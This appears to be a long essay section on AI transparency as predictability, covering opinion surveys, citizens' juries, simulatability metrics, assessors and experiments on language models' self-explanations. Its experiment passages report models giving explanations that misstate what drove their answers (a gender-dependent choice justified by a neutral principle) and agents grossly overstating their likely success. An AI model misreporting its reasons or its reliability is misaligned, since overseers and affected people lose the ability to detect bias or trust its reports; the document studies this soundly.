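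People can want regulation for reasons unrelated to opacity, such as protecting jobs or children, so most of these figures are weak evidence about the six complaints. Support for a power to obtain safety information from developers is an exception, because that power would let an outsider check what a company says. But an outside check reassures only people who trust whoever carries it out. Across the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British opinion research, concludes that people trust neither governments nor technology companies to implement regulation effectively on their own.

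Polls of general worry are even less informative about opacity. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. People can expect harm even if they believe engineers understand their models perfectly, for example because they think the models' owners will misuse them. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that across 32 countries nearly as many people are excited about AI as are nervous, and that they are often the same people.

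### When an explanation costs accuracy

People may be less likely to ask for an explanation if it means giving up speed or accuracy. The UK researchers told people that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. They then asked how people would weigh the two. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, 37% thought humans should make these decisions, and 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the 62% presumably includes many of the people who wanted humans to decide. Those people would rather have no AI system making the decision than a more transparent one.

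Psychologists got a different answer when they left out the option of a human decision-maker. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK. They first asked people to rate how important it was for an AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), in each of twenty real applications. They defined "explainable" as meaning that someone could explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms. The median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only made a recommendation to a person. In two follow-up studies with representative samples, the average rating across applications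 was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in the UK, above the "moderately important" midpoint.

To find out what drives these ratings, the researchers wrote four versions of each of five cases, such as an AI that allocates vaccines, with high or low stakes and a resource that was or wasn't scarce. High stakes raised the rated importance of explainability by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The researchers also varied the AI's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and the ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

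Participants in two further studies had to choose between accuracy and explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In the larger study, of 1,344 Americans, the average answer favoured accuracy, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many individual answers must have favoured explainability. High stakes and scarcity pushed people further towards accuracy, although both had made explainability seem more important when people rated it alone. These effects were extremely small in the larger study, where each participant saw only one version of a case, whereas participants in the smaller study could compare all four.

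The reversal makes sense if high stakes make people want both accuracy and explanations more. Someone whose medical treatment depends on an AI wants it to be right and wants to know the reasons for its decision, but she would choose accuracy if she could have only one.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 8% in the UK survey, though the slider's design probably explains some of the difference. One end of the slider was an AI that was "not at all accurate", whose explanations would be of little use however clear they were. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy by the number of mistakes an AI makes, which may have made it sound more attractive. The UK respondents, by contrast, weren't told how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Neither study tested the kind of choice a public body is likely to face, such as whether to give up two percentage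 points of accuracy for a rule that people can read.

People don't always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The benefits office's points rule gives every claimant the same score as its network does, so the office can use the readable rule without losing accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues point out that accuracy and interpretability often conflict in practice but need not, whereas participants in the slider studies had to assume that they did.

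### Two citizens' juries

People answering a survey give each question a few seconds' thought, while a citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public to hear evidence and reach a considered judgement. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries in England, each with 18 members who sat for five days. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, one met in Coventry and the other in Manchester, and the organisers recruited jurors through radio, newspaper and job advertisements.

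The jurors spent two days learning about AI and the relevant law from expert witnesses. According to the Jefferson Center, a nonprofit involved in the juries, one expert argued for putting performance first and another for putting explainability first. The jurors then considered four scenarios: two from healthcare (one of them stroke diagnosis), one from recruitment, and one from criminal justice. For each scenario, they compared three AI systems with different combinations of accuracy and explainability.

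Van der Veer and colleagues found that jurors favoured accuracy over explainability in healthcare, but valued explainability at least as highly as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. They conclude that citizens may value explanations in healthcare less than professionals often assume.

The jurors' reasons suggest that explanations matter more to them when people can act on them. Those who emphasised accuracy mentioned the impact of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. Those who emphasised explainability said explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects, and help humans find and correct a system's biases. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for her next application, but a stroke patient has little use for knowing which part of the scan mattered, at least until doctors have treated her. High stakes alone can't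 account for the jurors' preferences, because a criminal case can matter as much to someone as a hospital visit.

Thirty-six people can't represent a country, and the experts and scenarios may have shaped their conclusions. But the jurors heard the case against their own view before they voted, which hardly any poll respondents have done.

### What people do with explanations

None of this research shows what people would do with an explanation if they got one. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes rather than choices, on the grounds that people could rarely yet choose between AI systems that differed in how interpretable they were. Attitudes formed without such choices can be unstable. In an extra version of the slider experiment that did not mention how widely stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity no longer had a significant effect. Surveys that list concerns also suggest worries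 that people might not have thought of themselves. The 54% who picked "difficult to understand" for welfare decisions might have named something else if simply asked what bothered them.

"Explanation" is also an ambiguous word to put in a survey. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023) argues that users want the kind of reasons a person would give, while most technical tools produce information that is mainly useful to developers. One such tool shows a doctor which region of a chest X-ray contributed to a prediction of pneumonia, but not how the model got from that region to pneumonia. Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, also describe clients who preferred the simplified explanation to the model itself, even though the explanation was less accurate, partly because it confirmed what they already believed. Some clients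 wrongly took it to show what caused the outcome.

Rozario and Čevora conclude that rigorous testing would serve users better than explanations. They compare AI to medicines that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, even though the doctors don't know how. They draw on experience from their own projects, not a study of users, but the juries' preference for accuracy in healthcare fits their conclusion well. The comparison works less well for benefits decisions. If tests showed that 95% of the office's fraud flags were correct, a flagged claimant would still need to know what had counted against her to find out whether her flag was among the other 5%.

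### Which complaints the public shares

Surveys directly support complaints about undisclosed use, missing reasons and absent responsibility. The support for disclosure is the broadest, since it comes from 30 countries. People also want reasons when asked about them alone, but many would give up an explanation for a more accurate decision, particularly in medicine. The UK researchers asked only whether it would be hard to know who was responsible, and a person can know that without being able to make them put anything right. The support for appeals suggests that people want to be able to do this too.

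There is only indirect evidence on whether people object when outsiders cannot find an AI system's errors. People want regulators who can demand safety information, and 54% worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations. But that is a worry about errors happening, and the researchers did not ask whether people object that outsiders cannot find them.

The public may well object to secrecy and to unforeseen behaviour, but these surveys don't show whether it does, so only the critics' arguments support those two complaints. A person who finds a decision "difficult to understand" may be facing a company that won't explain it or a model that nobody can explain, and none of the surveys distinguishes between the two. None included a question about whether it matters that developers can't foresee what their own models will do.

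## Transparency as being able to predict behaviour on unseen inputs

Under one definition, a system is transparent to an observer to the degree that she correctly predicts its outputs on inputs whose outputs she has not seen. That degree depends on what information she is given and which range of inputs is considered. She does not have to look inside the model, just as a driver can know that her car will slow down when she brakes without knowing how the brakes work.

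The outputs must be new to the observer, because otherwise the test measures memory. The benefits office's three facts allow only eight combinations, so an adviser with a list of all eight results could recite them without predicting anything. For most AI systems, nobody could write such a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that people can almost never test a system completely when its task is complex, because they can't list every scenario in which it may fail.

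### Where the definition comes from

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They wanted to summarise a large set of images by showing people typical examples together with odd ones that the typical examples miss. In a pilot study, four men looked at groups of similar animals, such as kinds of fox, and tried to assign each new picture to its group. They got 87.5% right when they had seen both typical and odd examples, 75% with typical examples alone, and about 55% with random pictures or with the full set.

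The men were fastest with typical examples alone, so the most accurate method was not the fastest, and the definition doesn't specify whether accuracy or speed matters more. In slides about the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) lists the tiny number of participants among his questions. The study also tested whether people understood a set of images, which is easier than predicting a trained model's decisions. It is more useful as an early example of how to run such a test than as evidence for any one method.

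In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt credits the definition to Kim and colleagues and classes it as a definition of interpretability. He reserves "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system. Someone can predict a model's behaviour without understanding its parts. The benefits office's network gives the same results as the office's points rule, so an adviser who has the published points can predict the network's results for these claimants without understanding its weights.

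In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014) argued that algorithms which take over social functions should be "predictable to those they govern". They compared this with the legal principle that judges follow precedent. Judges do so even though methods keep improving, because people can only write contracts if they know how courts will enforce them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky listed predictability separately from transparency, by which they meant that programmers can inspect the algorithm.

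Their version is hard to meet because an ordinary citizen must be able to make the prediction before she acts. A claimant would have to know how moving will affect her score while she is still deciding whether to move. Retraining the office's network every month might improve the scores on average but make this impossible.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests of whether a person can predict a model's behaviour. One is forward simulation, in which the person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, an adviser who is certain that a claimant is honest should still predict an investigation if that is what the office will order.

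In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an explanation, an input and the model's output, and works out what would have to change to get a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants of this test. In a common one, the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the person predict twice. The first time, she sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. The second time, she also sees an explanation of the original answer, so any improvement comes from the explanation.

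Suppose the benefits office investigates a claimant who reported late, moved recently and is self-employed. She asks an adviser whether she would have avoided the investigation if she hadn't moved. The adviser knows only that late reports and recent moves matter, so he says yes. He is wrong, because she would still have scored 4, which is enough for an investigation. He would have been right about a claimant who was not self-employed, whose score would have dropped from 5 to 3.

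### Measuring how much an explanation helps

An observer can be right often without knowing anything, if one output is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore measure the improvement that an explanation brings, which they call the simulatability gain:

gain = Acc(with) − Acc(without)

Acc(with) is the share of correct predictions that observers make with the explanation, and Acc(without) is the share they make without it. An observer who already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

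normalised gain = (Acc(with) − Acc(without)) / (1 − Acc(without))

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it misled the observer.

The benefits office example has only eight kinds of claimant, so we can check every case. Suppose that all eight are equally common, and that the adviser, who has been told only that late reports and recent moves matter, predicts an investigation for every claimant with both.

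| Late report | Moved | Self-employed | Score | Investigated? | Adviser's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | Yes | Yes |

With no information, the adviser does best by always saying "not flagged", which is right for 5 of the 8, or 0.625. With the information, he is right for 7 of the 8, or 0.875. The gain is 0.25 and the normalised gain is 0.25/0.375, or about 0.67, so the explanation removed two thirds of his mistakes.

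A second adviser might hear only that late reports matter most, and predict an investigation for everyone who reported late. She is also right for 7 of the 8, so she has the same gain. But her one mistake is a false alarm about a claimant who reported late and did nothing else, while the first adviser's mistake leaves a claimant unprepared for an investigation. A claimant would probably prefer the false alarm, but the gain doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. A third adviser who heard that any one of the three facts triggers an investigation would be right for only 4 of the 8, and his normalised gain would be −0.33.

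The result also depends on which inputs the observer faces. The first adviser is always wrong about late, self-employed claimants who haven't moved. If half the people who come to him fit that description, he will be wrong half the time, although neither he nor the office has changed.

To make the test fair, Mayne and colleagues compare real records that differ in no more than two features. Changing one fact at a time misses cases where facts work in combination, and random edits can produce inputs that make no sense, such as a medically impossible patient. If the new input is too different from the original, the observer needs information that no explanation of the original answer would contain. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. That doesn't help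 anyone predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model assigns to the bill.

Results so far depend heavily on the task. Mayne and colleagues found normalised gains of 11% to 37% when 18 language models explained their own yes-or-no answers about such records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models' explanations of unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts did not help observers. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The observers in both studies were other language models, and human observers may do better or worse.

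Mayne and colleagues use the gain to measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the output. A gain is some evidence of faithfulness but not proof, as the adviser's case shows. His predictions become much better when he assumes that the office checks whether a claimant has both reported late and moved, even though neither the points rule nor the network checks this.

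### Assessors: predicting whether a model will succeed

Many users need to know only whether a model's output will be right, not exactly what it will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that researchers should concentrate on predicting "validity indicators" such as correctness and safety. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether its owner could have predicted the failure matters more than whether she can explain it afterwards.

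She can't learn this from an average success rate. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time on average. One fails on winding roads, so a passenger with a map can tell when to avoid it. Another fails in fog, and two more are affected by a mixture of bends and fog. The failures of the remaining two follow no simple pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a real model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A user can't tell from that score how likely the model is to solve a particular problem, even if she knows the problem is easy.

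Researchers can train a second model, called an assessor, to make these predictions case by case. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, propose a benchmark that scores language models together with their assessors. For each task i, the assessor gives a probability aᵢ that the model will succeed, and the result vᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference over n tasks:

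Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ − vᵢ)²

A perfect assessor scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Predicting a 90% chance of success adds only 0.01 to the sum when the model succeeds, but 0.81 when it fails.

*PredictaBoard* illustrates the idea with two systems. One has an accuracy of 0.66, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other has an accuracy of 0.50, but its assessor scores 0.029. A forecaster who knew only each system's average accuracy and predicted it for every task would score 0.224 on the first system and 0.25 on the second. The assessors therefore reduce the forecaster's error by about 41% on the first system and 88% on the second.

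If the benefits office had to accept every output, it should choose the more accurate system, which makes 34 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 50. But if it can send doubtful cases to a caseworker, the less accurate system may be better, because the office knows fairly well which half of its outputs to trust. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure how many cases an assessor can let through while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit, such as 5%. In their illustration, the less accurate system scores higher on this measure. Real assessors are much weaker than the imaginary ones in the illustration, and in the paper's tests almost no cases got through at limits stricter than 5%.

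*PredictaBoard* hides the model's answer from assessors, partly so that a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead them. A model's own forecast can also be unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some AI agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks had predicted success at 77%.

If an assessor is itself a network that nobody understands, users learn when a model will fail but not why. Zhou and colleagues try to provide both. They rate each task from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and estimate the level each model can manage on each scale. If a task needs level 4 on a scale where the model manages only level 2, the assessor can predict failure and a user can see which ability is missing. Assessors built on these ratings predicted success better than assessors that used the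 text of the task, especially on new kinds of task.

A system that one observer can't predict may be predictable to another with more data or a better method. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor could achieve with a given amount of data, time and computing power. More effort might reveal a pattern in the failures of the two erratic self-driving systems, if there is one, but it can't remove error that is due to chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster says 70% before every toss, and her Brier score will average 0.21 however long she studies the coin.

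### When the setting changes

Someone who can predict an AI's behaviour on familiar kinds of input may not be able to predict it in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can know about an AI's decisions in a changed setting from its past behaviour alone.

They make assumptions that favour the observer. The AI always makes the decision with the best expected result according to its "world model", a mathematical description of cause and effect that fits the AI's behaviour. The world model is exactly right about the effects of each decision in the original setting. The observer has full data on those effects and knows what result the AI is trying to achieve.

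Bellot and colleagues then define two degrees of predictability. An AI is weakly predictable in the new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if she can rule out the dangerous decision.

In their main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which naturally have healthy blood pressure. The AI's makers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Two world models fit all the earlier data perfectly but make different predictions for these patients.

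| Setting | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, under either world model | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| With the drug, under one world model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| With the drug, under the other world model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

The data don't determine which world model the AI has. In the data, the two types with naturally healthy blood pressure both do well on B, and one of them does well on A. The other three types never had healthy blood pressure in the original setting, so the data don't show how they would respond once a drug gives it to them. With the drug, between two and five types might do well on B, and between one and four on A. B's advantage could therefore be anything from −2 to +4 types out of five, which matches the limits of −0.4 and 0.8 that Bellot and colleagues calculate. Since the range includes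 both negative and positive numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

She could do so if the new setting were more like the old one. Suppose that nine of ten types already had healthy blood pressure, and that eight of the nine did well on B and four on A. Only one type would be uncertain, and B would work for more types than A however that type responded. Data from several different settings help in the same way, because fewer world models fit them all.

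In the worst case, the observer and the AI know that the setting has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour then lets the observer rule out any decision. Relaxing their assumptions, they also find that the range of possible decisions widens if the AI's world model is only approximately right, or if the AI pursues something that merely correlates with the intended result. Knowledge of what causes what can narrow the range again.

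These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee from behaviour alone. An observer with good reason to think that training favours some world models over others could still often guess correctly. Two world models that produce the same behaviour might also look different to someone who could examine the inside of the AI, which is one of the better arguments for trying to do so.

The benefits office could have the same problem if it changed its forms slightly. Suppose it starts recording how many times a claimant has moved, and enters a 2 where the network has only ever received a 0 or a 1. The network has matched the points rule on all eight kinds of claimant, but we can't infer from this what it will do with a 2.

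### Reliable failure and rare disaster

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. If the benefits office investigated every claimant, anyone could predict its decisions, but nobody would think the office had improved. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts this and recommends balancing predictability against performance, and *PredictaBoard* combines the two in its scores for the same reason. The fact that bad systems can be predictable is a weak objection to this definition if transparency is supposed to be different from quality. Robodebt's formula was easy to predict, which is partly why critics could show so quickly that it was wrong.

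Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because they barely change an average score. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and causes a disaster in one of them. An observer who always predicts that nothing will go wrong is right 99.99% of the time, and her Brier score is 0.0001. A second observer, who gives every case a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, gets almost the same score, although she has correctly warned of an important risk that the first observer missed.

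It helps to count separately how many of the disasters an observer foresees. The first observer foresees none. The adviser at the benefits office, who was right for 7 of the 8 kinds of claimant, foresees two of the three kinds of investigation. But testers can only count disasters that happen, and rare ones take a lot of testing to find. If testers see no disaster in 10,000 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow about 300 disasters in a million cases, and the estimate holds only if real cases resemble the tests.

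### The stronger chess player

Predicting exact outputs is sometimes impossible even when a system is well designed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't have entered a good move for every position, because there are too many positions and because they were much weaker players than Kasparov. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to predict its moves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves herself.

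One objection appearing alongside Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is that somebody could in theory do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Such hand simulation is a matter of understanding how the system works inside, and nobody could finish it in a reasonable time.

The programmers still had good reason to expect that Deep Blue's moves would lead to a win, and they were right. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with a weak player who watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. In any given position, she would guess the same move for either player, the best one she can see, but she still expects Kasparov to win. *Vingean uncertainty* generalises from such cases: as a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

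A commenter quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* replied that this isn't special to intelligence, since people can't predict a single coin toss but can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. The commenter is right, so the lesson for transparency applies to coins as well as chess programs. Whether a process is predictable depends on which of its properties the observer tries to predict.

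The natural reply to the chess argument is that observers should predict the properties that matter. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants the wording to surprise it, but also wants to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade customers. Similarly, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that a very capable system's specific actions may be unpredictable even if the programmers do everything right and the system is safe. They admit that this could sound odd, like an engineer saying she has no idea how her aeroplane will fly but assuring everyone that it is very safe.

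The reply is good, but it works better for chess than for most other tasks. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and Deep Blue could only move pieces. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "not harmful to humans", and a system that acts in the world can affect it in many more ways. The programmers' confidence also depended on knowing that Deep Blue searched for winning moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that for more general systems, people would have to verify what the system is trying to do. Even this may not be enough, since the observer in the medical example knew the AI's goal and still couldn't predict which treatment it would choose.

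Before anything goes wrong, somebody also has to decide which properties matter. A developer might predict its model's accuracy very well but never think to predict whether the model will deceive people. The company that sells a system may choose different properties from the people the system affects. The benefits office might want to predict how many investigations will uncover fraud, while a claimant wants to know whether she will be investigated.

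### Which complaints predictability answers

Predictability most directly answers the complaint about unforeseen behaviour. A developer can say which properties of its model it can predict, on what range of inputs and how accurately, and outsiders can test these claims on new inputs. This answer is partial because it doesn't cover properties nobody thought to predict, and it becomes much weaker when the setting changes.

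This kind of transparency also partly answers the complaint about uncheckable error. An auditor who can predict the office's result for all eight kinds of claimant can see that it investigates two of the four self-employed kinds and only one of the other four. To find out whether those investigations are mistaken, she also needs to know who committed fraud. Training an assessor requires the same information, which the office collects only for the people it investigates.

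Being able to predict a system's behaviour does not answer the complaint that its decisions come without reasons. A claimant who is told "You will be investigated" has a prediction but nothing to contest. An adviser could help her more if he could predict how a different fact would have changed her result, but he would then be giving her an explanation.

Predictability does little to answer complaints about secrecy or undisclosed use. Outsiders may learn to predict a secret formula's results by watching enough of them, even if the owner discloses nothing. A claimant who doesn't know the score exists can't try to predict it.

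Predictability does not make anyone answer for harm either. A court or regulator would still have to do that, but predictability can help those who try to hold somebody responsible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that liability often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and argues that the test should be whether any available and diligent method could have foreseen it. If a good assessor would have predicted a failure, a developer that never built an assessor would find it harder to claim that the failure was a surprise.

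## Experiments on how well people and models predict AI behaviour

The first careful tests of predictability used human observers and small models. In most of the newer tests, language models predict the behaviour of language models.

### Two earlier studies with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 university students to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted first without explanations and then with them. In the forward simulation test, the network had got half of the cases wrong, so a student who ignored the network and always gave the right answer would score 50%.

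Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation, and only two clearly helped. A method called LIME, which lists the facts that counted for and against a result and gives each a weight, raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Showing students a similar case from the network's training data raised their accuracy by nearly 10 points when they had to predict the effect of an edit. Even these gains may be overstated, because the main results include 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if no explanation works.

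One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but useless. According to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for the network to classify the review as positive. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network classified it as negative. The explanation didn't indicate what the network would do without "bittersweet". Students who had seen explanations of various kinds predicted this case correctly 7 times out of 13.

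The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its result. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions. Students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of all the methods, which didn't clearly improve their predictions. A developer therefore can't find out whether an explanation helps users predict a system's behaviour by asking them to rate it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation understandable) from both utility (whether it helps them do something) and faithfulness.

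*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied a model simple enough to show people in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants used a formula to help them estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. The formula used either two facts about a flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants saw the weights. All versions predicted the same prices for ordinary flats, so any difference in what participants did came from how the researchers presented the model.

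In an online experiment on pricing flats, people who saw a formula based on two facts about each flat were best at predicting its output. People who saw a formula with all eight of its weights were worst, doing worse even than people who saw no weights. Muehlhauser had suspected in 2013 that readable models stop being transparent as they grow, but he was thinking of models with thousands of rules, far more than the eight weights that were too many for people in this experiment.

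Being able to predict the formula did not make people better at using it. They followed it no more closely, although copying it would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers attribute this to information overload, because the difference nearly disappeared when they added a note that the flat was unusual.

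This weakens the case that predictability helps outsiders find errors. An observer can predict a model's output exactly and still not notice that the output is wrong.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues tested whether large language models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. They used 18 models, including some of the best available in early 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about records from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers to 7,000 altered cases, with and without the explanations.

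Every model's explanations helped observers on average, removing 11% to 37% of their mistakes (the normalised gain). No model's explanations raised accuracy by more than 10.8 percentage points. Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest level of ability, bigger models were not consistently better.

The normalised gain also differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. The same principle still required driving straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

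Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. GPT-5.2's explanation gave readers no reason to suspect that gender mattered, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to detect discrimination by asking a model for its reasons. The wider pattern was more reassuring. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often about the effects of education and occupation than about those of other facts, but the rate was no different for race, sex and age. The researchers infer that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated judgements and were not hiding bias. They did not test models that had an incentive to misreport their reasons.

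Some failures were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even an ideal observer could reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. Models' own explanations were better in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, and they may be right, but the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7%, nearly nine tenths as much, with one from another model that had been given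 only the question and the answer.

### When people are the observers

Those observers were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and models as observers. An observer saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some background knowledge.

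Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted better without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

Explanations barely helped the 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without them and 63.4% with them. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that could be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but their human results only weakly support this. The explanations did make the volunteers feel that they understood GPT-4 much better, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

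The volunteers' written comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. For instance, one volunteer read in an explanation that American schools give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and worked out that GPT-4 would not consider every pupil guaranteed a lunch. Explanations did harm when they contained a persuasive detail that did not settle the new question. One volunteer abandoned a correct first guess after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

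Hong and Roth also found that their language model made the same prediction as the human volunteers only about 60% of the time; random guessing would match them on about half of yes-or-no questions. This is a problem for research that uses language models as cheap substitutes for people. Mayne and colleagues showed that explanations help one model predict another's behaviour, which matters if developers use AI to supervise AI, but the same explanations may help a patient or a claimant much less.

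### Explaining strange behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, studies unexpected behaviour in models' responses to prompts from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out an example and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that produces random numbers from two values, named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model because the function did not treat the values as a maximum and a minimum.

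Observers had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations did not help. Two models were then trained on reports of earlier investigations to name the causes of their behaviour and the edits that revealed them. Their new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and they helped only the weak observers and misled the strong ones. The strongest observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose from a wrong explanation.

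The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. This is plausible, since a patient's record contains a short list of facts, and a decent explanation will probably mention the ones that matter. A long conversation contains many more possible causes of a model's behaviour, including the name of a variable.

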